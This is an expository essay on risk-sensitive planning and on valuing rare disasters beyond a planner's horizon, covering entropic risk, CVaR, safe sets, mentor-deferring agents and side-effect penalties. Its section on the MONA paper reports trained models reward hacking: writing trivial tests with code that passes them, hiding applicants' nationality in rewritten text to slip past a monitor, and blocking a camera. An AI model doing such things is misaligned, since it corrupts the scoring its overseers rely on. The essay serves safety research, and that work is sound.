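V = −(1/θ) ln(1 − p + p exp(θL))

The table uses θ = 1 and p = 1 in 10,000.

| Loss L | Plain average | Entropic value |
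|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0005 | −0.015 |
| 9.2 | −0.0009 | −0.69 |
| 15 | −0.0015 | −5.8 |
| 20 | −0.002 | −10.8 |
| 50 | −0.005 | −40.8 |

The plain average falls in proportion to L. The entropic value barely changes at first, then falls steeply once L passes ln(1/p)/θ, which is 9.2 here and is the loss at which p exp(θL) equals 1. For smaller losses, the disaster adds almost nothing to the 1 inside the logarithm, but for larger losses it outweighs everything else and V is close to −(L − 9.2). The planner then treats the disaster as nearly certain, except that it subtracts a fixed 9.2 from the loss because the disaster is rare. Making the disaster ten times rarer raises the value by only 2.3.

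### What a learner misses

If a learner draws 10,000 samples of this continuation, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the disaster. In that case, it estimates both p and the continuation's value as 0. If L is 20, its estimate of the plain average is off by only 0.002, but its estimate of the entropic value is off by 10.8.

The errors are lopsided. A learner that sees the disaster once estimates the value correctly, and one that sees it twice estimates −11.5, which is only slightly too low. Across many such learners, the estimates average about −7. A learner would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster.

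Selection error makes this worse. If ten continuations each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophic loss, and the learner has 10,000 samples of each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them shows no such loss in its samples. A planner that picks the highest estimated value will pick a continuation like that.

A planner that knows how large the disaster would be can do better. After 10,000 samples without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in 10,000, which gives a value of −11.9. This is close to the true value of −10.8 because, when L is large, the entropic value depends on p only through its logarithm. But the planner has to know that a loss of 20 is possible, and it can't learn this from samples that contain no disaster.

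Using a learned average at the edge of the lookahead also hides the disaster. Even with perfect data, a network trained to predict average returns would value this continuation at −0.002. Applying the entropic formula to that single number gives −0.002 again, because the average doesn't distinguish a rare large loss from a certain small one. The network would have to learn the average of exp(θ × loss) instead. With L = 20, exp(θ × loss) is 1 on an ordinary run and about 485 million after a disaster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many disasters the data happen to contain.

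Networks also give similar states similar values. Suppose one state in 10,000 loses 1,000, the rest lose nothing, and the network can't tell them apart. Minimizing squared error then gives every state a value of −0.1. This is correct on average, but it doesn't help a planner avoid the one bad state.

### How much data caution requires

Several recent papers have worked out how many samples a learner needs to find a good policy when it judges policies by entropic value. Mortensen and Talebi proved in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) that this number must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

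Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, studied problems with a fixed number of steps, H, where the learner can gather data only by playing from the start. When the tolerated error ε is small, their lower bound on the number of runs is proportional to

(SAH/ε²) exp(θG)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the largest total reward possible in a single run. The proof for a cautious learner uses a problem where failure has a probability of about exp(−θH). The reward at each step is at most 1, so a failure can lose about H, and this probability is the switch point from the table above. Failures are just common enough to affect the entropic value, and the learner needs about exp(θH) runs to see one.

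With θ = 1, the factor exp(θG) is about 22,000 for G = 10 and 485 million for G = 20. For a learner that optimizes only the average, the corresponding bound grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

Essakine and Vernade also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors, when ε is small. Guarantees for earlier methods required a factor of exp(2θH). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) makes the same improvement for discounted problems that never end, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. The learner in that paper can query a simulator from any state without having to reach it first, but rare events are still rare in the simulator, so the exponential factor remains.

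These are worst-case bounds, and many problems are easier. A designer can also shrink the exponential factor by choosing a smaller θ, because the factor depends only on the product θG. With θ = 0.1 and G = 20, the factor is only 7.4. But the disaster that loses 20 then lowers the value by only 0.006, about three times as much as it lowers the plain average. A mildly cautious learner can therefore manage with little data, but the rare event barely affects its valuations.

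### Losses with no known limit

So far the disaster has had a fixed size, but many real losses, such as insurance claims, roughly follow a power law. Suppose the chance of losing more than x is 1/x², for every x above 1. The average loss is 2, but exp(θx) grows faster than any power of x, so its average is infinite for every positive θ, and the entropic value is minus infinity. An option with only a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing a loss from this distribution is also worth minus infinity. Adding a payment of a million doesn't change that value, so the planner has no way to rank these options.

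An estimate from data will be finite, but it doesn't converge as the sample grows, because it depends almost entirely on the single largest loss. With θ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the largest loss is typically about 120 and the estimate is about −111. With a million samples, the largest loss is about 1,200 and the estimate is about −1,190.

Infinite values can arise even when every step has a small, known loss. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) gives an example with two plans, each with a 50% chance per attempt of reaching a goal. The first loses 1 per attempt and the second loses 2. The first is better for any number of attempts, yet with θ = ln 2, about 0.69, both are worth minus infinity. Reducing θ to 0.3 solves the problem in this case, giving values of −2.4 and −7.8, but with power-law losses no positive θ is small enough.

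A planner that knows a quantity is normally distributed will still forecast it with a power-law tail if it has to estimate the standard deviation with no prior idea of its size. If the planner knows the mean and standard deviation, the chance of a result more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion. If it knows the mean but has to estimate the standard deviation from nine observations, the chance of a result more than six estimated standard deviations above the mean is about one in 10,000. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law after any finite number.

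Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, based what he called the dismal theorem on this. He calls a tail fat if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially, and argues that uncertainty about how a system works tends to fatten the tails of any forecast about it. Because his planner's utility is a power function of consumption, its expected utility is an average of exponentials of consumption growth, the same kind of average as in the entropic value. With a fat tail, the expected benefit of one more unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything now to have slightly more if disaster strikes.

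Weitzman illustrated the tail with 22 published studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. He combined them, added a rough allowance for gases released by the warming itself, and estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

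William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and utility falls steeply enough as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility would pay almost anything to remove an arbitrarily small risk of total ruin. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, fat tails don't necessarily justify more spending on prevention than thin ones. Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

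The critics are right that the infinity depends on an assumption about utility in the very worst cases, where nobody has evidence. But removing the infinity doesn't settle how cautious to be. Weitzman made the answer finite with a parameter for how much society would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. He acknowledged that the results depend critically on that parameter.

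The same thing happens to the planner facing power-law losses if a designer caps them. The table gives losses as positive numbers.

| Largest loss allowed | Average loss | CVaR, worst 1% | Entropic loss, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 19 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 19.9 | 986 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 | infinite |

The entropic loss is mostly a report of the cap. A designer who adds a cap for convenience has in effect chosen the answer.

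CVaR barely depends on the cap once the cap is well above 10, where the worst 1% of losses begin. At the 1% level, it is at most 100 times the average loss, so it is finite whenever the average is. It also leads to a smaller error when a learner misses a disaster. For the disaster that loses 20 with probability 1 in 10,000, CVaR is 0.2, so a learner that never saw it is wrong by 0.2 instead of 10.8. But the error is smaller because CVaR gives the disaster much less weight, so a planner using it would give up only 0.2 to avoid the risk.

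CVaR is also sensitive to how quickly the tail falls. CVaR at 1% is 20 if the chance of losing more than x is 1/x^2, 65 if it is 1/x^1.5, and over 700 if it is 1/x^1.1. Extreme-value methods estimate this exponent from the largest losses in the data and extend the curve beyond them. With 10,000 samples and a true exponent of 2, the largest 100 losses give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.2. The true loss with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded is 1,000, but an exponent estimate within two standard errors of 2 could put it anywhere from about 460 to 3,200.

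That range is wide, but it gives some information about losses larger than any in the data. The method assumes that the worst events follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones. The example with a single disaster has no moderate losses, so there is no pattern to extend.

Heavy tails make even the average loss harder to learn. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that the average of |loss|^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. In the worst case, the learner's total excess loss over T runs grows as T^(1/α). At that rate, cutting the excess per run to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs if α = 2, 1,000 times if α = 1.5, and 100,000 times if α = 1.25. Their method skips the largest losses and corrects for the bias this causes. This works well for learning an average, but a planner concerned with extreme losses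 can't leave them out.

### Disasters to which the model gives no probability

The entropic value can also be described as a game, which shows why an unseen disaster has no effect on it. An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to hurt the planner, but incurs a penalty of 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Raising a probability from zero makes the divergence infinite, so the opponent can never use a disaster that the planner considers impossible.

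*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives a five-state example in which the model assigns zero probability to a catastrophic state. The average value under the model is 57.5. An opponent who can change the model's probabilities within a fixed limit on KL divergence can lower the value only to −3.4. When the same numerical limit applies instead to Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, the opponent puts 40% of the probability on the catastrophe and lowers the value to −345.

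In the earlier example, suppose the budget can move 1% of the probability onto the disaster that loses 20. A planner that knows the true p assigns the continuation a value of −0.202, and one that missed the disaster assigns it −0.200, so the missing data hardly change the value. For two outcomes like these, Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the rule gives the same value as CVaR at a level that depends on the budget.

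The designer now has to supply a list of possible disasters, the severity of each, its distance from ordinary states, and the size of the budget, none of which the data could provide. Ganguly and Křetínský tie the budget to the planner's uncertainty about which of several listed environments it is in. The budget shrinks to zero as that uncertainty disappears, so it offers no protection if the dangerous environment isn't on the list.

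Their worked example also shows that a lower value doesn't always mean safer behaviour. A planner can sprint across a bridge, which is fatal if the environment is hostile, or crawl across, which is always safe. It starts sprinting once it is 98.3% sure that the environment is friendly, exactly when a planner with no caution would. The thresholds match because the opponent can move probability onto a fall under either action, so both actions carry the same penalty, which cancels out.

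### Learners that forget

A learner can forget a disaster it has already experienced. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to learn the value of each action and usually train on a store of recent experience. Once the learner avoids disasters, new safe experience gradually pushes the old disasters out of the store. The network then forgets how bad the disastrous states are, and the learner drifts back to them. A larger penalty for disasters doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the examples. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every state doesn't forget in this way, but such tables are impractical for large problems.

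Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which they call a fear model. It works as follows:

1. When a disaster happens, the learner saves the last few states before it in a permanent danger store, and saves earlier states in a safe store.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two stores and learns to predict whether a disaster is near.
3. The learner subtracts λ times this prediction from the target it uses to update its action values.

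With ordinary training, the learner kept returning to disasters even in very simple problems, but with the fear model it learned to avoid them indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tried Atari games, treating each lost life as a disaster. The fear model raised scores in Seaquest and Asteroids, and in Asteroids it also reduced the number of disasters. The improvement was largest in Freeway.

The fear model overstates the probability of disaster because half of its training examples come from the danger store. If 0.1% of all states are dangerous and a particular kind of state leads to disaster 1% of the time, a perfectly trained fear model would output a risk of about 91%. The output is useful as an alarm, but the designer has to choose λ by trial instead of calculating it from the size of the loss.

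Lipton and colleagues prove that the added penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the chance that the best policy is in a danger state. The guarantee is good if the best policy stays well away from danger but weak if it passes close to it, as in Pariente and Indelman's pushing task. The method keeps a learner from forgetting disasters it has already seen, but it can't help before the first one, because the danger store starts empty.

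### Playing safe and gambling near ruin

When a planner's values do take ruin into account, it can behave cautiously without a concave f. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models an agent with a position on a line, like an amount of money. If the position reaches zero, the agent is ruined and the problem ends with a fixed penalty. At each step the agent can make a safe move or gamble, and its reward is the change in its position. The agent knows all the probabilities and maximises the average discounted reward, with no aversion to risk. Chen solved 495 versions of the model.

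| | Growing prospects | Declining prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | +1 | −16 |
| Gamble | 65% chance of +24, 35% chance of −30 | 40% chance of +30, 60% chance of −50 |
| Average result of the gamble | +5.1 | −18 |
| Penalty for ruin | 100 | 100,000 |
| Best policy | safe in the 30 positions nearest ruin, gamble elsewhere | gamble in the 16 positions nearest ruin, safe elsewhere |

In the growing case, a lost gamble within 30 of ruin ends the problem and the agent loses all its future gains, so it is better to move away from ruin slowly and start gambling later. In the declining case, a safe move within 16 of ruin leads straight to ruin, while the gamble has a 40% chance of delaying it. Ruin is certain eventually, but discounting makes a later ruin less bad. Gambling was the better choice at the positions nearest ruin in all 69 declining versions that Chen tested.

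Chen also derives how unequally the agent's future value responds to wins and losses when prospects are growing. Far from ruin, the agent always gambles. Let u be the amount by which the risk of ruin lowers the value of its position. The immediate rewards cancel, so u equals γ times the average of what u will be after the gamble. If a win multiplies u by z, a loss that is r times as large multiplies it by z^(−r). Therefore

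γ[wz + (1 − w)z^(−r)] = 1

where w is the chance of winning and z is the solution between 0 and 1. The value lost after a losing gamble, divided by the value gained after a winning one, is

(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z)

In the growing example, γ = 0.95 and r = 1.25, so z is about 0.60 and the ratio is 2.23. If wins and losses were the same size, the ratio would still be 2.14, so most of the asymmetry comes from ruin rather than from their unequal sizes. The formula had a median error of 0.14% against the numerical solutions for 343 growing versions. Adding noise of up to half the size of a loss to the moves changed the ratio by less than 10%.

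A ratio above 2 resembles the usual estimates of loss aversion in people, though Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour. Even with such a ratio, the agent isn't cautious far from ruin, because both parts of the ratio shrink towards zero with distance. Ten losses away, u is only about 0.2% of its value near the boundary, and the agent gambles at every step.

A planner with a fixed entropic θ does badly in both examples when judged by average reward, the agent's own standard. When prospects are growing, any θ above about 0.012 makes the planner refuse the gamble at every distance from ruin, so it gains 1 per step instead of 5.1. When prospects are declining, any θ above about 0.015 makes it choose certain ruin in the last 16 positions. The safe move loses 16 plus the penalty, while a failed gamble loses 50 plus the penalty. Because the planner concentrates on the worst case, it gives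 up a 40% chance of survival to make that loss 34 smaller.

Chen also tested whether an agent could learn these policies without knowing the probabilities, using tabular Q-learning with 500,000 episodes for each example. The learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in the growing case and 1.00 in the declining case. But the learner started each episode at a random position and chose actions at random half the time, so it was ruined very often. The test shows that a learner can find the right values when ruin is common in its data, but a competent agent that rarely gets near ruin would have much less to learn from.

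In both of Chen's examples, the best action changes only where ruin is one move away, so a planner that looks one step ahead would choose correctly if it knew the penalty. It would fail if ruin came more slowly. Suppose the loss of 30 arrives as ten losses of 3 that the planner can't stop once they begin. From position 25, ruin comes at the ninth step, but a planner that looks five steps ahead predicts only that its position will fall to 10. If its value estimate is the same for every surviving position, it will take the gamble because the average payoff is higher. In a decline, it could make the opposite mistake and let the last chance to gamble pass before ruin is within five steps.

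Even a planner that can foresee ruin may underrate it if it counts everything past its lookahead as zero. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that loses its user if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 to satisfaction. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, while an extreme answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, 7, compared with 4.5 for the extreme one.

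Suppose satisfaction is at 10 and the assistant looks one round ahead. It can't lose more than 10, so it picks the extreme answer, which is now worth 9, over the moderate one, worth 8, and the question, worth 1. A heavier penalty for the very bad outcome wouldn't change this, because the assistant's loss would still be limited to 10, although its user might lose more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that agents near ruin tend to take risks when their horizon is short and protect themselves when it is long. In one of their examples, the agent stopped choosing the risky action only when its horizon was between 100 and 200 steps.

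A planner can get the same effect with a short lookahead if it assigns a value to still operating at the end of that lookahead. If that value is v, asking the question is worth 1 + v, giving the moderate answer is worth 8 + 0.9v, and giving the extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95v. The assistant asks the question once v is above 160, which is roughly the total gain from 23 more rounds at an average of 7 per round.

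## Planning without a value for the unseen future

A planner that cannot reliably estimate the value of the future beyond its lookahead can still restrict what it does. For example, it can require every plan to end in a safe state, or defer to someone who knows more. These methods also require knowledge about the future, but often less than a value estimate would.

### Safe end states

Predictive control is an engineering version of lookahead planning. A controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead and replans after each step. Suppose it drives a cart along a track that ends in a wall. At each step, the controller changes the cart's speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves a distance equal to its new speed. A controller that plans three steps ahead and checks only those steps for collisions can hit the wall. At speed 5 with 9 units of track left, a plan to move 4, 3 and 2 units passes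 the check. After the first step, the cart has speed 4 and 5 units of track left, but it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units to stop even under full braking.

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a safe set. This is a set of states from which a known fallback controller can keep the system in the set without breaking any constraint. For the cart, the set could contain every state in which it is stationary, with "stay put" as the fallback. Any plan that meets this requirement guarantees that another one will exist at the next step:

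1. The controller finds N actions that break no constraint and end in the safe set.
2. It carries out the first action. If the model is right, the cart arrives where the plan predicted.
3. The other N − 1 actions are therefore still possible and still lead to the safe set.
4. From there, the fallback supplies one more action that stays in the set, which makes a new plan of N actions.

The controller may find a better plan, but it can always use this one. So if it starts with a valid plan, it stays safe forever, and nobody has to assign a value to the future beyond the planning horizon.

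A cart that never moves satisfies the requirement, so designers usually add an estimate of the remaining cost to encourage progress. The requirement can also limit performance. A cart that must be able to stop within N steps can never go faster than N − 1, so with three steps its top speed is 2, however long the track is. A designer can remove this limit by enlarging the safe set to include every state with enough room to brake.

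The argument fails at step 2 if the model is wrong. If the brakes are weaker than modeled, the cart ends up somewhere else, and following the rest of the old plan may drive it into the wall. Designers often assume a limit on the error and keep the plan that far from any constraint. If each step can carry the cart 0.1 units too far, a three-step plan needs a margin of 0.3. A limit that is too low can make an unsafe plan look safe, while one that is too high may leave no valid plan. In 2018, Torsten Koller and colleagues proposed learning the size of the errors from data, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

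A controller can also learn the safe set. In 2018, Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli published a method that builds the set from states the system passed through on earlier successful runs. If the system is deterministic, the controller can repeat what it did from those states, and the set grows as later runs reach new ones. In a random system, past success is weaker evidence that a state is safe, because a rare failure may not have occurred in the earlier runs.

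Training a classifier to recognise safe states brings back selection error, because the controller searches for plans that the classifier accepts. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe states and its errors are independent. If the controller checks 100 plans that all end in unsafe states, there is a 63% chance that the classifier accepts at least one.

### Deferring to a mentor

A designer can use a safe set only if someone knows which states are safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for environments where nobody can list every bad outcome. The agent has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it.

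The agent keeps a set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. To decide, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. A plan's worst-case value is its lowest expected reward among these models, and the agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value. All values lie between 0 and 1.

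| World model | Probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and picks plan A, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model. Plan A's worst-case value then drops to 0.1, so the agent picks plan B. This is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, with β determining which probability distributions the agent considers.

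To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It hands over if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, such as one drawn from between 0 and 2. If its own worst-case value is 0.5 and the mentor would earn 0.9, it hands over 20% of the time. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is 0.

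Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor goes to zero. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps handing over and learns from the results. The agent can also surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever β is.

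The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. The proofs put no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

Another theorem covers events that have never happened before, provided a program can detect them within time and memory limits that the designer sets. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although the mentor might.

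The proof pairs the true world model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed until then. With a high enough β, the agent includes the second model among its models. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or hands over control.

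The agent can therefore avoid a disaster that is missing from its data and that nobody has described to it. But this may require a β very close to 1. If w is the true model's initial probability and c is the twin's probability divided by the true model's, the chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw). With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this bound at 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise w, and if w gets close to 1, β = 0.99999 is enough.

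The theorem covers only events that an action causes immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster later also counts as an event, but it may be too complex for the chosen limits. The agent also avoids good events that have never happened, because each of them has a twin model too.

Cohen also presented the agent on the AI Alignment Forum, under the name michaelcohen (2020). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that it wasn't clear whether a method that has no information about human values could be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Another reader pointed out that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

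Cohen had already conceded part of this in his post, writing that he didn't know how useful the agent would be with β set high enough for people to trust it, and that it might never become much better than a human. The exact agent also requires far too much computation, so he suggested approximating it with an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

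Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about the agent's usefulness. They argue informally that with β = 0.99 it could exploit any pattern it was 99% sure of, and that people overlook many such patterns. This is plausible, but the safety theorem may require a β much closer to 1, and an agent that cautious could exploit far fewer patterns.

### Approval in place of a long-run value

An overseer can also score the agent's actions instead of choosing them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores in reinforcement learning when the reward doesn't fully capture what the designer wants. An ordinary learner takes all later rewards into account, so it may learn a first step that serves only to corrupt the scoring of a later one. The paper calls this multi-step reward hacking.

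MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises

immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In a variant, the agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps and receives the approval score at the end. This is ordinary lookahead with a person's judgement as the value at the planning horizon.

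Farquhar and colleagues prove that training in this way gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer with its current action, and it could also pursue a long-term plan for reasons that don't come from this training.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The rewards depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the code passed, but not on how much of the problem the tests covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to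 act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. With MONA, its score was close to the best possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on that score. The monitor probably mattered little, because the ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality indirectly when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

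The third task was a small grid world with two blocks, where the agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers made the approval scores noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without obstructing the camera.

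These results show that the mechanism can work, but the researchers designed the tasks to invite this kind of hacking, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each.

The hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision and the approval score reflected the result. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. An overseer therefore has to judge an action by whether it looks sensible in advance.

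MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. Training for approval also favours actions that the overseer overrates, so each step has to be small enough to judge accurately.

The agent also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

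### Keeping later tasks possible

An agent can also damage the future by accident, because its reward usually covers only the current task. A robot that has to carry a box across a room loses no reward if it breaks a vase on the way. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. Like option value, this gives the agent a reason to keep possibilities open, in this case tasks that people might set later.

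Each later task is to reach some goal state. A task that would take the agent n steps scores γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, and an impossible task scores 0. The added reward is proportional to the average score. With ten tasks, each ten steps away, and γ = 0.99, the average is 0.90. If breaking the vase makes three of them impossible, the average falls to 0.63. The agent has to know how to do each task, but the designer doesn't have to list side effects or know which task will come next.

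However, the added reward encourages the agent to interfere with other people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt, because any later task involving the sushi would be impossible once the customer had eaten it.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the agent's situation with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If a task would take n′ steps from the baseline situation, the task scores γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline, so tasks that need the sushi score 0 whatever the agent does, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that in environments without chance, the added reward alone never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline.

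The table shows the average number of times per episode that agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect in three other grid worlds.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Later tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails in the last two worlds because the task requires an irreversible step. The agent loses that reward anyway, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The last two rows use exact calculations. When a neural network estimated the task scores instead, the agent with a baseline still caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase, 0.22 with the box and 0.53 in the two-coin puzzle.

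Choosing the baseline is the hardest part. It isn't always clear what doing nothing means, since a driver who lets go of the wheel can crash. Krakovna and colleagues leave this question open. It also matters when the agent is assumed to start doing nothing. Suppose the agent opens a door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline restarts at every step, then once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

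Krakovna and colleagues therefore start the baseline at the beginning of the episode, but this can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have fallen and broken, may then put the vase back to match the baseline. Continuing the task reward for as long as the vase is intact removes this incentive.

Chance also makes an agent's effects hard to measure. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should compare the outcome of its action with what this particular visitor would have done otherwise. A simulator can repeat the same random events with and without the agent's action, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

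When the designer knows which tasks are likely, the planner can take their expected effort into account. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that moves blocks between coloured regions. A planner that considers one task at a time moves a block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again for the next task. The paper's planner includes the expected effort of later tasks, so it puts the block in the white region immediately, which takes slightly more effort at first. This method does assign a value to the unseen future, and the designer can justify that value only if the assumed tasks resemble the real ones.

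### What cautious planners fail to learn

An agent that avoids whatever it can't value gathers no evidence about it. *The Learning Trap*, an essay Dan Pandori posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, simulates this problem. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the text and the code, and Pandori reports that he reproduced the results. The essay responds to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that people understand the long-run effects of their actions too poorly to compare them. If so, the aim of doing good impartially gives no reason to favour one option over another.

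In the first simulation, each agent has 500 turns. On each turn, it can try one of ten projects or do nothing, which is worth 0. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Each trial reveals the project's value plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Two of the agents start with a range of estimates for each project, from −1.5 to 1.5, and update the whole range as data arrive.

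| Agent | Average total over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Uses a single probability distribution for each project | about 661 |
| Uses a range, picks at random among options it can't rule out | about 670 |
| Uses a range, acts only if the worst estimate is above 0 | 0 |
| Picks a project at random | near 0 |

The difference between the first two agents is within the noise. The cautious agent did not act in any of the 300 runs, which follows from the assumptions. Its worst estimate starts at −1.5 for every project, so it tries nothing and never gets the data that could change the estimate. After n trials with an average result of y, the worst estimate would be (ny − 6)/(n + 4), so about seven trials would typically be enough to make it positive for a project worth 1.

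The agent that picks at random starts with the same range of estimates. At first, it can't rule out any of the 11 options, including doing nothing, but by turn 100 it has fewer than two left on average. The range therefore does little harm here. The cautious agent fails because it does nothing whenever it can't tell which option is better.

This simulation favours action because an agent that picks a bad project loses only a little and can switch. In another simulation, the agent chooses once between two actions with opposite values and never learns the result. Its guess is no better than a coin toss, so a cautious agent loses nothing on average by abstaining.

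A third model allows for a larger loss. A familiar activity is worth 1 per turn. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per turn with probability p, and otherwise causes a single loss of c, after which the agent returns to the familiar activity. Over T turns, trying the unfamiliar activity is better if p is above (c + 1)/(c + 1 + T). With c = 50, this threshold is 0.84 for 10 turns and 0.09 for 500. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore try the unfamiliar activity if it has 500 turns, because every value in that range is above the threshold.

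But the answer depends heavily on c. If the loss is 5,000, the threshold for 500 turns is 0.91, and staying with the familiar activity is better for every value in the range. The case for exploring is therefore weakest when the unknown option may be catastrophic.

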